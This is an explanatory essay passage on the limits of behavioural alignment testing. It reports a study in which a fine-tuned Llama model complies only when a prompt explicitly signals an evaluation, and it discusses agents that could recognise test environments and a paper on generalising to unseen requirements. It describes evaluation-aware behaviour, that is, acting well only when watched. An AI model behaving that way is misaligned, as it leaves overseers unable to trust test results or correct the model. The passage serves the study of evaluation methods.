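Any behavioural test assumes that the learner behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves that without this assumption, passing a finite test doesn't identify a model's objective. It only places the model in a group of models that all behave well under test conditions and may differ elsewhere. A model can behave differently outside the test without intending to deceive. It could have learned habits that depend on the style of the test questions, much like the student that answered in French only when a prompt contained a woman's name.

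Santos-Grueiro built an example by ordinary fine-tuning of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. It complied perfectly when the prompt contained explicit signs of an evaluation, but not when the prompt indicated one indirectly. This shows that such models can exist, but not how common they are.

Rational robots with a fixed reward function, as in the theorems of Brown and colleagues, cannot behave differently just because they are being tested. A real robot might, and it could easily recognise the environments in their two-policy test, because every state offers the same odd choice between staying forever and a gamble. Santos-Grueiro still considers behavioural tests useful for finding failures and for measuring compliance under the conditions tested. For conclusions beyond those conditions, he recommends adding evidence from inside the model.

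*Alignment via Generalization* (2026) represents what people want as a large population of requirements instead of one true reward function. Each requirement has its own measure of error, distribution of examples and error limit. The paper then studies whether a learner will also meet requirements from this population that it has not seen. This relies on another form of the fixed-state-distribution premise, since the unseen requirements have to come from the same distribution as the ones it has seen. The guarantees do not establish that this distribution captures what people intend.
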